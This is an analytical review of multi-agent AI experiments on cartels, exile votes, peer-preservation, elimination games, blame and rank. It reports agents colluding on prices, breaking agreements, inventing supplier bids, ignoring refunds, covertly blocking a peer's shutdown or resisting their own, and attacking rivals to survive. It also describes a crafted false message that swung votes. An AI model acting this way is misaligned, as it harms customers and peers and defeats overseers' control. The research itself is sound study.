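In a later contest, the agents broke agreements more often. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. According to the trade publication Vending Times, Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Unless those 11 breaches were spread thinly over many separate runs, its rivals kept making agreements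 with it after it had broken earlier ones.

Models from the same company also differ in how readily they form cartels. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. It reported in another post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, that Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. When Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion. The reward was the same for all three, so their training must have affected how readily they proposed a deal.

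### Who bears the loss

These experiments are good evidence that agents will coordinate for a reward, and that a private channel makes this easier. They are much weaker evidence that agents will turn on a teammate. When the sellers fixed prices, the harm fell on customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers and ignored refunds, which again harmed people outside the group of competitors. In Colosseum, the measured harm was a lower team score or an average loss among the outsiders.

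The incentives partly explain this. Every seller outside a price cartel can undercut the members, so the members would like all their rivals to join. The fourth agent in the Triumvirate's market may have profited from being left out, since it could sell just below the cartel's price. The majority game rewards exclusion because the members of a coalition divide a fixed sum, so each extra member reduces the others' shares. The market experiments therefore can't rule out that an agent that fixes prices readily would still divide a budget fairly.

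Some agents did pick out a rival. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 planning to sell stock to a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan targeted one peer, but a single agent made it, for direct profit. Zelda's move against Francesco was made by a pair against a teammate, but it may have been efficient. A stricter test would give a majority control of something that can't be shared without loss, as in Rehm's fishery when the fish run short.

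In the team of four, the tester and the writer would probably first use a private channel to agree on who does what. They would have more reason to block the programmer's requests if they got any money it didn't spend, and a developer could remove that reason by giving each agent its own fixed budget.

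## Whether agents remove a peer or protect it

Unlike a price cartel, which can't expel a competitor from the market, agents that vote on membership can expel a teammate. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they would. In Rehm's fishery, agents wrote laws to exile each other, and voters told to put their own survival first approved exile more often. In experiments by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, agents went against their assigned tasks to prevent a peer's shutdown.

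### How agents govern the fishery

The fishery is a commons, a shared resource that its users can destroy by taking too much. Five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If a full lake holds 100 units, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, because the 50 left behind grow back to 100. An agent whose catch and savings come to less than seven units in a round drops out for good.

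The game has three versions. In the abundant one, capacity stays at 100 and the lake can feed all five agents. In the middle one, capacity falls to 65, and all five can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. In the harsh one, capacity falls to 56, and the lake can sustain only four.

After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law, written as code. Software tests the code on a copy of the game, and the agent that proposed the law gets up to two chances to fix any errors. Voters then read a one-sentence summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects, which might include "Jack: REMOVED from the game". If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal it. The instructions list membership among the things a law may change but don't suggest removing anyone.

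Rehm tested eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral Large 3 and Small 4. All five agents in a run used the same model, and each model played each version five times.

### Many exile laws, few exiles

Agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Across the three versions, 16.9% of their 2,171 proposals would have removed someone immediately. Only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches. In the abundant version, exile was only permitted, though a group could still run short if it overfished. Even there, 91 of 852 proposals would have removed a member immediately, and two of those passed.

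Being able to make laws barely helped groups that faced a real shortage. In the harsh version, one of the 40 groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with none of the groups that couldn't. Groups did better with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Eleven of 40 then finished without starvation, and all eleven removed members to do it.

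### Whether the votes show a coalition

Nearly all the exile laws (98.3%) named no agent in their code. They set out a rule, such as removing the newest members, and the preview showed which agents it would remove. Agents often stopped supporting their own law if it would exile them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own exile law 85% of the time when the preview named a peer, and 3% of the time when the preview named Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models favoured their own survival in this way.

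A law written without a target is weak evidence of a plot against one member, and there is little sign of a plot in the votes either. In the harsh version, agents voted on 118 exile laws whose previews named the agents they would remove. Of these laws, 91 would have removed at least two members. If a law removes two of five agents, the three that stay have enough votes to pass it and would have more fish to share. Yet agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, and agents it would have removed voted for it 6% of the time. One of the 91 laws passed.

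Self-interest explains the votes of the agents facing exile, but the agents that stood to keep more fish didn't vote as a self-interested coalition would. They may have been reluctant to remove anyone, or reluctant to pass laws at all, since groups in the harsh version approved less than a quarter of all proposals.

The only law that passed removed four of the five agents, including its author. Three of those four voted for their own removal, and the fifth agent voted against the law. This group was also the only one in the harsh version to avoid starvation without extra help.

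Another case looks more like a majority turning on a peer. After one agent starved, the remaining four voted three to one for a law that removed one member. The three could have made a deal, or each could have decided separately that four agents were too many. An observer would need to check whether they had agreed on the target beforehand and whether they also voted together on laws that didn't affect their survival.

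### What changes a vote on removal

Rehm also tested the vote outside the game. Each model read about a fishery and a law that would remove one named agent, either the voter or a peer, and then voted once. The fish supply varied, and some ballots began with an extra note. The table gives the share of ballots that approved the law, averaged over three levels of supply and trials with and without extended reasoning.

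| Note on the ballot | Removing a peer | Removing the voter |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| The removed agent leaves unharmed | 51.2% | 21.2% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% |
| Members have a duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% |

The note about self-interest raised approval of removing a peer by 13 percentage points. Approval rose in seven of the eight models and fell in Qwen 3.5 Flash. The note also described the other agents as selfish and told voters to distrust appeals to the common good, so the increase is stronger evidence of how much an instruction can influence a model than of what agents would do without one.

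Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by only 10 points. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, which means many of them approved the removal despite that concern.

Timing had a much larger effect. Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when it would remove someone. Approval was 8.3% when the preview named an agent that the law would remove immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only if the stock later fell below a threshold. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two thirds of those who saw the usual summary mentioned the removal in their reasons. In a follow-up, naming the agent that would later be removed lowered approval by 5.5 percentage points when that agent was a peer and by 38.6 points when it was the voter.

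None of these figures measures how willing agents are in general to remove a peer. A ballot that named a peer for immediate removal received 50% approval in the first test and about 14% in the second, which used a different law and no extended reasoning.

### Agents that protected a peer

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and their colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that agents instead protected a peer. Kahn describes the experiments in a Fortune article, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). In a fictional company, one agent had to assess another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would have led to the other agent's shutdown. No prompt told the first agent to prevent the shutdown, but all seven models tested, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, acted to prevent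 it in a significant share of trials.

How often they did so depended on the model and the peer. The most striking rate, 99.7%, came from Gemini 3 Flash when it had a history of good relations with the peer, so it isn't typical of the study. Models also protected peers with which they had a bad history, but less often. Most models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeals process.

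A peer's presence could also make a model more likely to resist its own shutdown. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro resisted shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner".

The set-up counts as permitted, because the agents had the means to interfere and no instruction to do so. It wasn't fully unprompted, since the agents learned about their relationship with the peer from documents the researchers supplied. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behaved this way. Possible causes include role-play, patterns in the training text, and safety training that gave models too broad an idea of harm.

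Song says her team's prompts didn't stress how important the goal was, which weakens one alternative explanation. Google DeepMind had traced much of models' resistance to their own shutdown to prompts that did. The behaviour also appeared when the researchers ran one scenario with Gemini 3.1 Pro in software that companies use for real agents. This makes a fault in the laboratory software a less likely cause, but the scenario was still invented, so role-play remains possible.

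Protecting one peer can harm another. If the tester knows that a bad report will end the programmer's run, it might pass faulty code, and the writer would then have to write help text for a website that doesn't work. If either the programmer or the writer had to be removed, the tester's favourable report could lead to the writer being removed instead of the programmer. The scenarios Kahn describes involve only one agent and the peer it protects, so they can't show whether agents would still protect a peer when doing so harms a third agent.

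### A contest that requires eliminations

Some games make removal compulsory. In Del Giudice and colleagues' Exclusion, agents must name a peer to remove in every round. Agent Island, a contest inspired by the television show *Survivor*, also has agents give speeches to the whole group, and only one agent can win. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) analyses 999 games involving 49 models.

Each game has seven players, which know each other only by made-up names. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private talk, makes a speech to the group and votes in secret to eliminate someone. The eliminated players then choose a winner from the last two. As in Exclusion, players are instructed to vote someone out. Nobody tells them to form alliances, but an ally's vote helps a player survive.

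In one game that Murphy prints in part, players XTFR and ZJLW privately agreed not to vote against each other in the first round, and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. XTFR later made a no-vote pact with a third player, PXBB. In the third round, with five players left, all three voted against QSZX, which was just enough to guarantee its removal. In its speech, QSZX had accused XTFR and PXBB of coordinating, because they used nearly the same phrases. All three voters cited its focus on such accusations as a reason to remove it.

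This is good evidence of a coalition, since players made private agreements and cast matching votes, and another player lost as a result. The evidence for a fixed bloc of three is weaker. PXBB called its pacts "guardrails, not a bloc". Another player, FDDZ, claimed the three had all voted against QSZX in the previous round, but ZJLW said it had voted against someone else. In the fifth round, XTFR and PXBB eliminated ZJLW despite its earlier pact with XTFR. One would expect agents dividing a fixed prize to form an alliance just large enough to win and then turn on a member. But this is one game, and Murphy leaves to future work whether clusters of collaborating models form regularly.

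Across the full set of games, models did favour others from the same developer. Murphy found that when the two finalists came from different companies, eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI, at 15.7 points. The estimate for Anthropic was 3.7 points, which could easily be chance, and those for Google and xAI were also too uncertain to establish an effect.

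The players were anonymous, so loyalty to a company's name is an unlikely cause. Models from one developer may value the same qualities in a speech. The voters had also already been eliminated and were choosing a winner, so the result doesn't show that models spared others from the same developer in the elimination rounds, where such favour could have supported a bloc.

### Why agents might remove one peer and protect another

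The fishery and shutdown experiments conflict less than they seem to, because agents in the fishery also kept most of their peers by voting down the laws that would have removed them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part in both studies, objected to a peer's shutdown in the Berkeley experiments. In Rehm's test of timing, it rejected the exile law on all 60 ballots that named an immediate victim. But it approved the delayed version on all 60 ballots, which a general wish to protect peers would not explain.

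Agents may respond differently depending on who decides to remove a peer. In the shutdown experiments, an agent's assigned task led to a peer's removal, and the agent could prevent it alone. In the fishery, the group decided by vote, and each agent had one of five votes. An agent might treat a shutdown as harm imposed from outside and an exile law as a decision the group is entitled to make. Neither study varied this factor alone. Rehm also ran a version in which one agent could enact laws without a vote, and all 32 exile laws in those games took effect. This shows how much the vote had protected members, though the software also prevented the removal of the agent in charge.

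There is better evidence that an agent's own survival matters. Rehm points out that the agents in the shutdown experiments lost nothing by protecting a peer, whereas in the harsh fishery keeping everyone meant that someone would starve. On the fixed ballots without extended reasoning, approval of removal was 50 points higher under fatal scarcity than under abundance. When the harsh game began with 100 units in the common treasury, exile laws that named a victim fell from 118 to 15. Eleven of 40 groups then finished without starvation, ten of them with all five members. If the agents had wanted to remove a peer for its own sake, the fuller treasury would have given them no reason to propose exile less often.

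Another difference is that the peer in the shutdown experiments came with a history, while on the fixed ballots it was just a name, "Blair". Chen's point-sharing games suggest that this could make a large difference. With 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents gave an established member of their group about 9 points out of 10 and a newcomer about 1.

A bad record can have as strong an effect as a good one. When a member of the group cheated, agents on 14 of the models gave it nothing, and nearly all of them gave up a point to disavow it publicly. If the other members excused the cheater, the share of agents that disavowed it fell to 44% on GPT-4.1, 42% on GPT-4o and 8% on o3. Chen's agents couldn't expel anyone, but this deference to the group could make a vote on exile depend on who speaks first.

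### Due process as a remedy

The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation by the agent, public evidence of it, and a warning in an earlier round. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions. With the note, approval of removing a peer fell by 28 points, nearly three times the effect of saying the peer would not survive, and it fell in all eight models. Rehm compares this with the appeals process that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for in the shutdown experiments, although no rule there mentioned one.

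A written rule isn't enough by itself, since more than a fifth of ballots still approved a peer's removal in breach of it. Without extended reasoning, the rule's effect averaged 14.6 points across votes on peers and on the voters themselves, and was close to zero for the four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Reasoning helped agents apply the rule. Under fatal scarcity, reasoning raised approval from 34 to 53 of 70 votes without a note, but lowered it from 30 to 18 of 70 when the note required due process.

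Software could enforce the rule more reliably. In the team of four, if the tester proposed cutting off the programmer's access to the budget, the system could block a vote until the log contained a breach by the programmer and an earlier warning. It would have to repeat the check when the removal took effect, because a delayed law can pass before anyone knows whom it will remove. Agents in the fishery enacted 66 exile laws whose previews named nobody, and 24 of these were in games where a member was later removed.

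The proof also has to come from a record that agents can't alter. In an exploratory test, Rehm used repeated trials to find a message that would change Qwen 3.5 Flash's vote. The resulting message was disguised as an official correction and falsely claimed that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to go. Approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40.

A rule that forbids exile without a violation protects a peer that has done nothing wrong, but it doesn't increase the supply of fish. In the harsh version, five agents can obey every rule and still not have enough to eat. The group then loses a member to starvation rather than exile, unless it has built up a reserve.

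## Whether blame falls on the agent at fault

Requiring a proven violation before exile protects innocent agents only if the group can work out who was at fault. Agents often get this wrong. The mistake may be honest or self-serving, and an observer who sees only the accusation can't tell which.

### A test for scapegoating

In a hypothetical example, five agents build the train-fare website in a chain, each working from the previous agent's output. A researcher runs the chain 100 times and plants one fault per run, 20 times at each agent. After every run, the group names a culprit. It names agent 3 in 44 runs and is right in 18 of them. It therefore wrongly blames agent 3 in 26 of the 80 runs when it was innocent, or 32.5%. The group wrongly blames one of the other four agents in only eight runs. Each of them was also innocent in 80 runs, so their average rate of wrongful blame is 8/320,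 or 2.5%.

The group clearly blames agent 3 too much. To find out whether this serves the accusers, the researcher can make the agent named as the culprit lose its computing budget to the others in half of the runs and face no consequence in the other half. If the rate of false blame is 32.5% in both halves, the accusers don't seem to be motivated by the budget. If the rate is 5% when the budget is safe and 60% when they can win it, they probably are.

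The researcher also needs to know whether the other agents are just joining in an accusation, so she has each agent name a culprit privately before it reads anyone else's opinion. If only agent 4 names agent 3 in private, and the rest do so after reading agent 4's message, then one agent made the accusation and the others conformed. She can also change the order of the agents. If the blame moves to whichever agent works third, it comes from the position.

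### A default culprit

In Arslan's supply chain with planted defects, each agent finished its step and filed a report, in which it could flag a problem and name the step where the problem began. When the defect was a missing record, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini named the first step in 95% of episodes, regardless of which step was at fault. Identifying one of five equally likely steps takes about 2.3 bits of information, and these accusations carried only 0.046 bits. Claude Haiku 4.5's accusations carried 0.715 bits, so the task alone can't explain why GPT-4.1 Mini kept blaming the first step. The agents could have left the suspected step blank, but they did so in fewer than 1% of the reports that flagged a problem, so many of the accusations may have been guesses.

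When each step belonged to a different company, GPT-4.1 Mini agents correctly located 37.2% of the defects that came from another company but only 6.1% of those from their own. Arslan tested whether the agents were protecting their own company and rejected that explanation. An agent at the faulty step finds the defect already present in the material it receives, so it looks for the cause further up the chain. When one company ran all six steps, leaving no other company to blame, accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect was. Dividing the chain among three companies hardly changed these figures.

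This is better evidence against company loyalty than against individual self-protection, since each agent had its own step in every version. But an agent that only wanted to clear itself could have blamed any other agent, and these agents nearly always blamed the one responsible for the first step, certifying raw materials. They did so 88% of the time even when the missing document was a final release check.

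### How an accusation spreads

Arslan then gave the reports to an auditor, a separate model that had to identify the source of the defect. In 95% of episodes, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had suggested. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suggested the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time, far less often than it would have by guessing. The same auditor found it 60.3% of the time when it read the original documents instead of the reports.

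When no agent had suggested the right step, deleting the line that named the suspected step from each report raised the auditor's accuracy by 41.2 percentage points. When an agent had suggested the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. On these figures, hiding the suspicions improves overall accuracy if the agents miss the true source in more than 14.7/(41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%, of cases. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents missed it in 59.5%. Wrong suspicions also misled stronger auditors. When the agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the source in 5.0% of cases with their suspicions and 28.1% without them.

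The auditor almost never started an accusation. In 7,996 episodes with no defect and no complaint, it accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 62.6% with Claude Haiku chains.

The same thing can happen when the agents audit each other. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents of a failed team voted privately on which parts of the system had caused the failure. An agent's vote against itself counts for more than a vote against another part, on the grounds that an agent has direct knowledge of its own work. In a system with seven parts that could be at fault, a vote against only oneself has a weight of 0.75, compared with about 0.61 for a vote against only one other part.

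The researchers tested three models on three sets of failures. One set contained 121 failures that occurred naturally in small teams, and the other two contained faults planted in a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a twelve-agent trading firm. The researchers varied what the agents saw before voting. The most useful procedure was to have each agent review the session alone and vote without reading the others' reviews. In all nine combinations of model and test set, this was more accurate than having a single model read the whole record, by up to 50 percentage points.

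Agents that read each other's reviews before voting tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other broke up the agreement but didn't restore accuracy. In the hidden-profile and herd experiments, agents followed the group when answering questions and making choices, and here they also did so when assigning blame. These agents had nothing to gain by naming the wrong culprit, so there is no need to assume they acted strategically.

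This suggests that in the team of four, the tester, the writer and the researcher should each write down what went wrong before reading the others' explanations. If they then accused the same agent, their agreement would be stronger evidence that it was at fault, though three copies of one model might still make the same mistake independently.

### Agents told to find a culprit

Some false blame comes from the instructions. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 episodes of a cooking game in which four GPT-5.4 mini agents had three minutes to make and serve soups. In three quarters of the episodes, a hidden prompt made Player 2 a bad teammate in one of three ways: it promised to do one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or slowed everyone down later by leaving half-finished ingredients on distant tables.

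At least one message directed a correction at Player 2 in 88–97% of the episodes with a bad teammate, depending on the kind. This is weak evidence that the agents can identify a culprit, because they might often send such messages to an innocent Player 2 as well. The corrections were also of limited use. The team recovered best when a single message named Player 2 and described what was wrong, for example that the tomatoes were already in the pot. Such messages appeared in 61% of episodes with the promise-breaker but only 31% with the agent that misplaced ingredients. When ingredients were misplaced, the symptom was a missing ingredient, and the cause was several moves earlier. The other agents often just repeated the same order to Player 2.

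Heo and colleagues also tried a stronger prompt, which told agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown and speak to them directly. In teams with the agent that misplaced ingredients, this prompt raised average output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups. But in teams with no bad teammate, output fell from 8.0 to 5.0. In the chat logs, the agents appeared to take ordinary delays as evidence that a teammate was failing and to issue unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the sender and the recipient.

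Arslan's auditor made a similar mistake when an early version of its prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, even in episodes where nobody had. In defect-free episodes where no agent had complained, the auditor accepted this claim 62.3% of the time with one chain model and 83.3% with the other. When a neutral prompt allowed it to report no defect, it never alleged one in such episodes. A developer who asks a team which member caused a delay should therefore expect a name, even if no one was at fault.

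### When blame helps an agent survive

None of those agents gained by accusing another. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents could gain by doing so. Four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, answered the same question over several rounds and read each other's earlier answers. The prompt told them that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

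A language model rated each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work, and attacks on opponents. The average of these four ratings is the study's measure of over-competition. On persuasive essays, this average rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under the threat of removal, and on research proposals from 0.25 to 1.15. The increase was much smaller on search questions with a definite answer, from 0.07 to 0.19.

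In one version, the agents also voted in each round on whose proposal was worst, and the one with the most votes had to leave. A language model looked through the votes for scapegoating, which the researchers define as deliberately giving opponents bad reviews to save oneself. Its scores rose as the eliminations went on:

| Round | Essays | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
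| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Part of this rise may come from the rules. A group of four agents that loses one member per round is down to two in the third round, when each can vote only against the other, so any criticism looks like an attempt to survive. The rules are less likely to explain the smaller rise between the first two rounds, because agents could still choose whom to vote against.

The study also can't show that the votes were unfair. The essays and proposals had no planted fault, and the models that usually lost also ranked lower on a public leaderboard, so the agents may have voted out the weakest work. Their language would still be evidence of strategic thinking. But an agent that criticises the worst proposal to save itself isn't scapegoating under the definition used for the five-agent chain.

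After the debates, the researchers told each agent at one point that it had lost, regardless of its real result, and asked how it felt about the outcome. In groups of four, the models accepted the punishment in at least 98% of cases. In groups of ten, with a more detailed questionnaire, the same four models argued at least 92% of the time that another agent deserved it more. An agent picked without regard to its result will usually be right about that in groups of either size, so the change probably has more to do with how the researchers asked.

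A fair judge that commented on each proposal after every round, using criteria such as novelty and feasibility, reduced the hostility. Over-competition on essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71, and attacks on opponents in the research-proposal task fell from 1.59 to 0.18. But accuracy on the search questions also fell, from 20% to 10%. A biased judge that always praised one agent led the others to flatter more. These results suggest that agents under threat pay close attention to whatever seems to decide who survives.

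*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested a harsher scenario. In 150 confirmatory runs, five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared a building under an automated system that made increasingly abusive demands. From the ninth turn, the system pressed them to target a member that contributed little. From the twelfth, they had to decide whom to eject into temperatures below freezing. Some groups had a visible leader, some had a hidden coordinator and some had no leader.

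Fukui argues that scapegoating and similar behaviour "could emerge without being experimentally induced" in this scenario. However, the script instructed the agents to look for a low contributor and to remove someone, so those parts of the behaviour count as instructed, although the agents could refuse and nobody told them whom to choose. The script also came close to supplying a victim, because one of the five personalities was a "silent observer". Giving that personality to a different agent in each run would show whether it attracted the blame.

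The experiment's main outcome is an index of "dissociation", built from the share of an agent's output that was private monologue and from counts of certain keywords. This index was higher with a hidden coordinator than with a visible leader. The study didn't measure blame, or whom the agents targeted or ejected, so the result can't show whether they scapegoated anyone.

### Credit and blame between two agents

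People tend to take more credit for a success than blame for a failure. If agents shared this bias strongly, teammates could start blaming each other even without any threat of removal. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B with 764 people in a foraging game. Players worked in pairs. Each chose how far to move towards food and a predator, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices. They shared the gain or loss equally, then each player rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 to 1.

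People rated their own responsibility 0.081 higher after successes than after failures, while agents rated theirs only 0.031 higher. When the predator attacked, agents also put less weight on who had taken the bigger risk, so cautious agents shifted less blame onto a bold partner than cautious people did. Each extra step towards danger relative to the partner raised a person's share of the blame by 0.066 and an agent's by 0.036.

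These ratings had no consequences, so they show how agents assign blame when they have no reason to be strategic. The study used one fairly old model, and the researchers set the agents' attitudes to risk through prompts. The agents also worked in pairs, so there was no third agent to join in an accusation. Still, the result makes it less likely that false blame in larger teams comes from a strong built-in tendency to excuse oneself.

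### When nobody takes responsibility

A group can also fail because no member treats a problem as its own. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the 1960s, John Darley and Bibb Latané began studying why people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could help.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect among Claude agents that wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

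The team's software usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share it caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Another model read the transcripts and found that teams on Mythos Preview tested the complete system less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed.

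A team of nine agents can be less likely to test a complete system than one agent working alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lone agent tests the complete system in 90% of runs, while each agent in the team has a narrower job and tests it in only 10%. If the nine decide independently, the chance that nobody tests it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, compared with 10% for the lone agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much of the safety gap these habits explained. Across the models, a single agent's safety score was 0.241 higher than a team's on a scale from 0 to 1. When they compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it, the difference shrank to 0.039. The habits therefore accounted for about 84% of the gap, although this comparison can't prove that they caused it. In a second task, a news recommender, teams showed similar habits, but these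 consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Some agents that noticed harm passed responsibility to a teammate. This is not necessarily scapegoating, since a programmer agent that says the fault lies in another module may be right. The problem is that neither it nor any other agent then acts. The researchers point out that developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks.

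Arslan also expected diffusion of responsibility. He told some agents that each had its own duty to report problems and others that they shared the duty. He predicted that sharing the duty would suppress reports more as the number of companies in the chain grew, but found no such pattern with either model. The two studies' tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that Arslan changed only the wording of the duty, while Srinivasan and colleagues compared an agent that had the whole job with agents that each had part of it.

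The results of the remedies tested fit this explanation. Telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with written safety requirements was the most reliable. A team that does this should still check where each fault came from, because an agent in charge of the whole system could easily be blamed by default.

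### Bias, strategy or neither

Of these experiments, only the elimination debate gives good evidence of strategy, because its agents stood to gain from a rival's removal and their stated reasons increasingly reflected this. The accusations against the first step in Arslan's chain come from a bias towards that position, and the wrong verdicts that agents reached after reading each other's reviews come from conformity, which is also a bias.

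The needless corrections in the kitchen came mainly from a prompt that told agents to look for a culprit, and the problem in the sepsis teams was that too few agents took responsibility. Neither failure was a case of bias against a member or of strategy. Fukui's scenario can't be classified because nobody counted the victims.

No experiment here both planted a fault and rewarded agents for blaming someone else, but a small change to Ma and colleagues' set-up could come close. Their search questions have correct answers, so the researchers could hold elimination votes on them and count how often the group removed an agent that had answered correctly. The evidence of scapegoating would be much stronger if this happened more often when removal was real than when the vote had no consequences, and if agents that had answered wrongly led the accusations.

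## Whether ranks form and agents compete for them

In debates with elimination, agents attacked their rivals to stay in the game, which is a different aim from ranking above them. Claims about rank come in three strengths, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that one agent defers to another. A stronger claim is that a stable order forms, so that over many jobs the writer keeps deferring to the researcher, and both keep deferring to the tester. The strongest is that agents compete for rank, as the writer would if it withheld a useful test result to make the researcher look less competent. A team could have a complete ranking even if no member had ever tried to move up.

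### How people infer rank

Expectation states theory, from sociology, tries to explain why some members of a group of equals quickly gain more influence than others. Members guess how good each of them will be at the task, partly from cues such as occupation, race or gender. These cues can affect the guesses even when they have nothing to do with the task. Those who seem likely to do well get more chances to speak, and the others judge their suggestions more favourably. Their growing influence then seems to confirm the original guess.

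Barkett describes the experiment by Joseph Berger and colleagues (1972) that tested this. They put pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel in separate booths and led each to believe that the other held a different rank. Both then judged whether a pattern contained more black or more white, saw the other's answer and chose again. The patterns were ambiguous enough that either answer was about equally likely. People who thought their partner outranked them deferred more often, although military rank has no bearing on how well someone judges patterns.

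### Titles and deference between two agents

Barkett adapted this design for pairs of agents that rated film reviews. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and others combined GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials. In the table, the first agent is always GPT-4.1 nano, and the gap is the second agent's deference minus the first's.

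| Second agent | Titles | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |

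One agent deferred much more than the other only when the prompts gave them unequal titles and didn't make the weaker model senior. In pairs of GPT-4.1 nano and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, making GPT-4.1 nano senior cut its deference from 76% to 37%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about as often as before. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo senior had almost no effect on either agent. Barkett concludes that ability overrides an assigned rank.

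GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply have ignored the titles, since it deferred in 74–78% of trials whichever title it had. Testing two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with unequal titles would show whether it responds to them at all. Ability alone did not produce a ranking either, since the two models deferred about equally often when their titles were equal.

GPT-4.1 nano even deferred more often to the weaker model than to its own copy (76% against 43%), which is odd if it was deferring based on its partner's ability. This may be partly because two copies often give a review the same rating. When the agents already agree, neither can move towards the other, so the trial counts as no deference.

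The wording of the titles mattered a great deal. In a pilot study, the prompts described only credentials and experience, much as in studies of people, and the gap was 6 points, which could easily be chance. The final prompts named a team leader and stated whose judgment "takes precedence". Barkett accepts that the agents may have treated this as an instruction about whom to believe. Their deference is therefore close to instructed on the four grades of set-up, whereas people in the Air Force experiment needed only a cue to defer.

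These models are also small or old, and newer ones may make more use of what they are told about a peer's expertise, as Pappu and colleagues' stronger teams did. But deferring to a real expert could reflect good judgment as much as status. A test of status would have to give impressive credentials to an agent that knows no more than the others.

Barkett's agents met only once and had no memory of earlier partners, so the experiment can show that a title affects a single decision, but not that a ranking lasts.

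### Whether an order forms in a larger group

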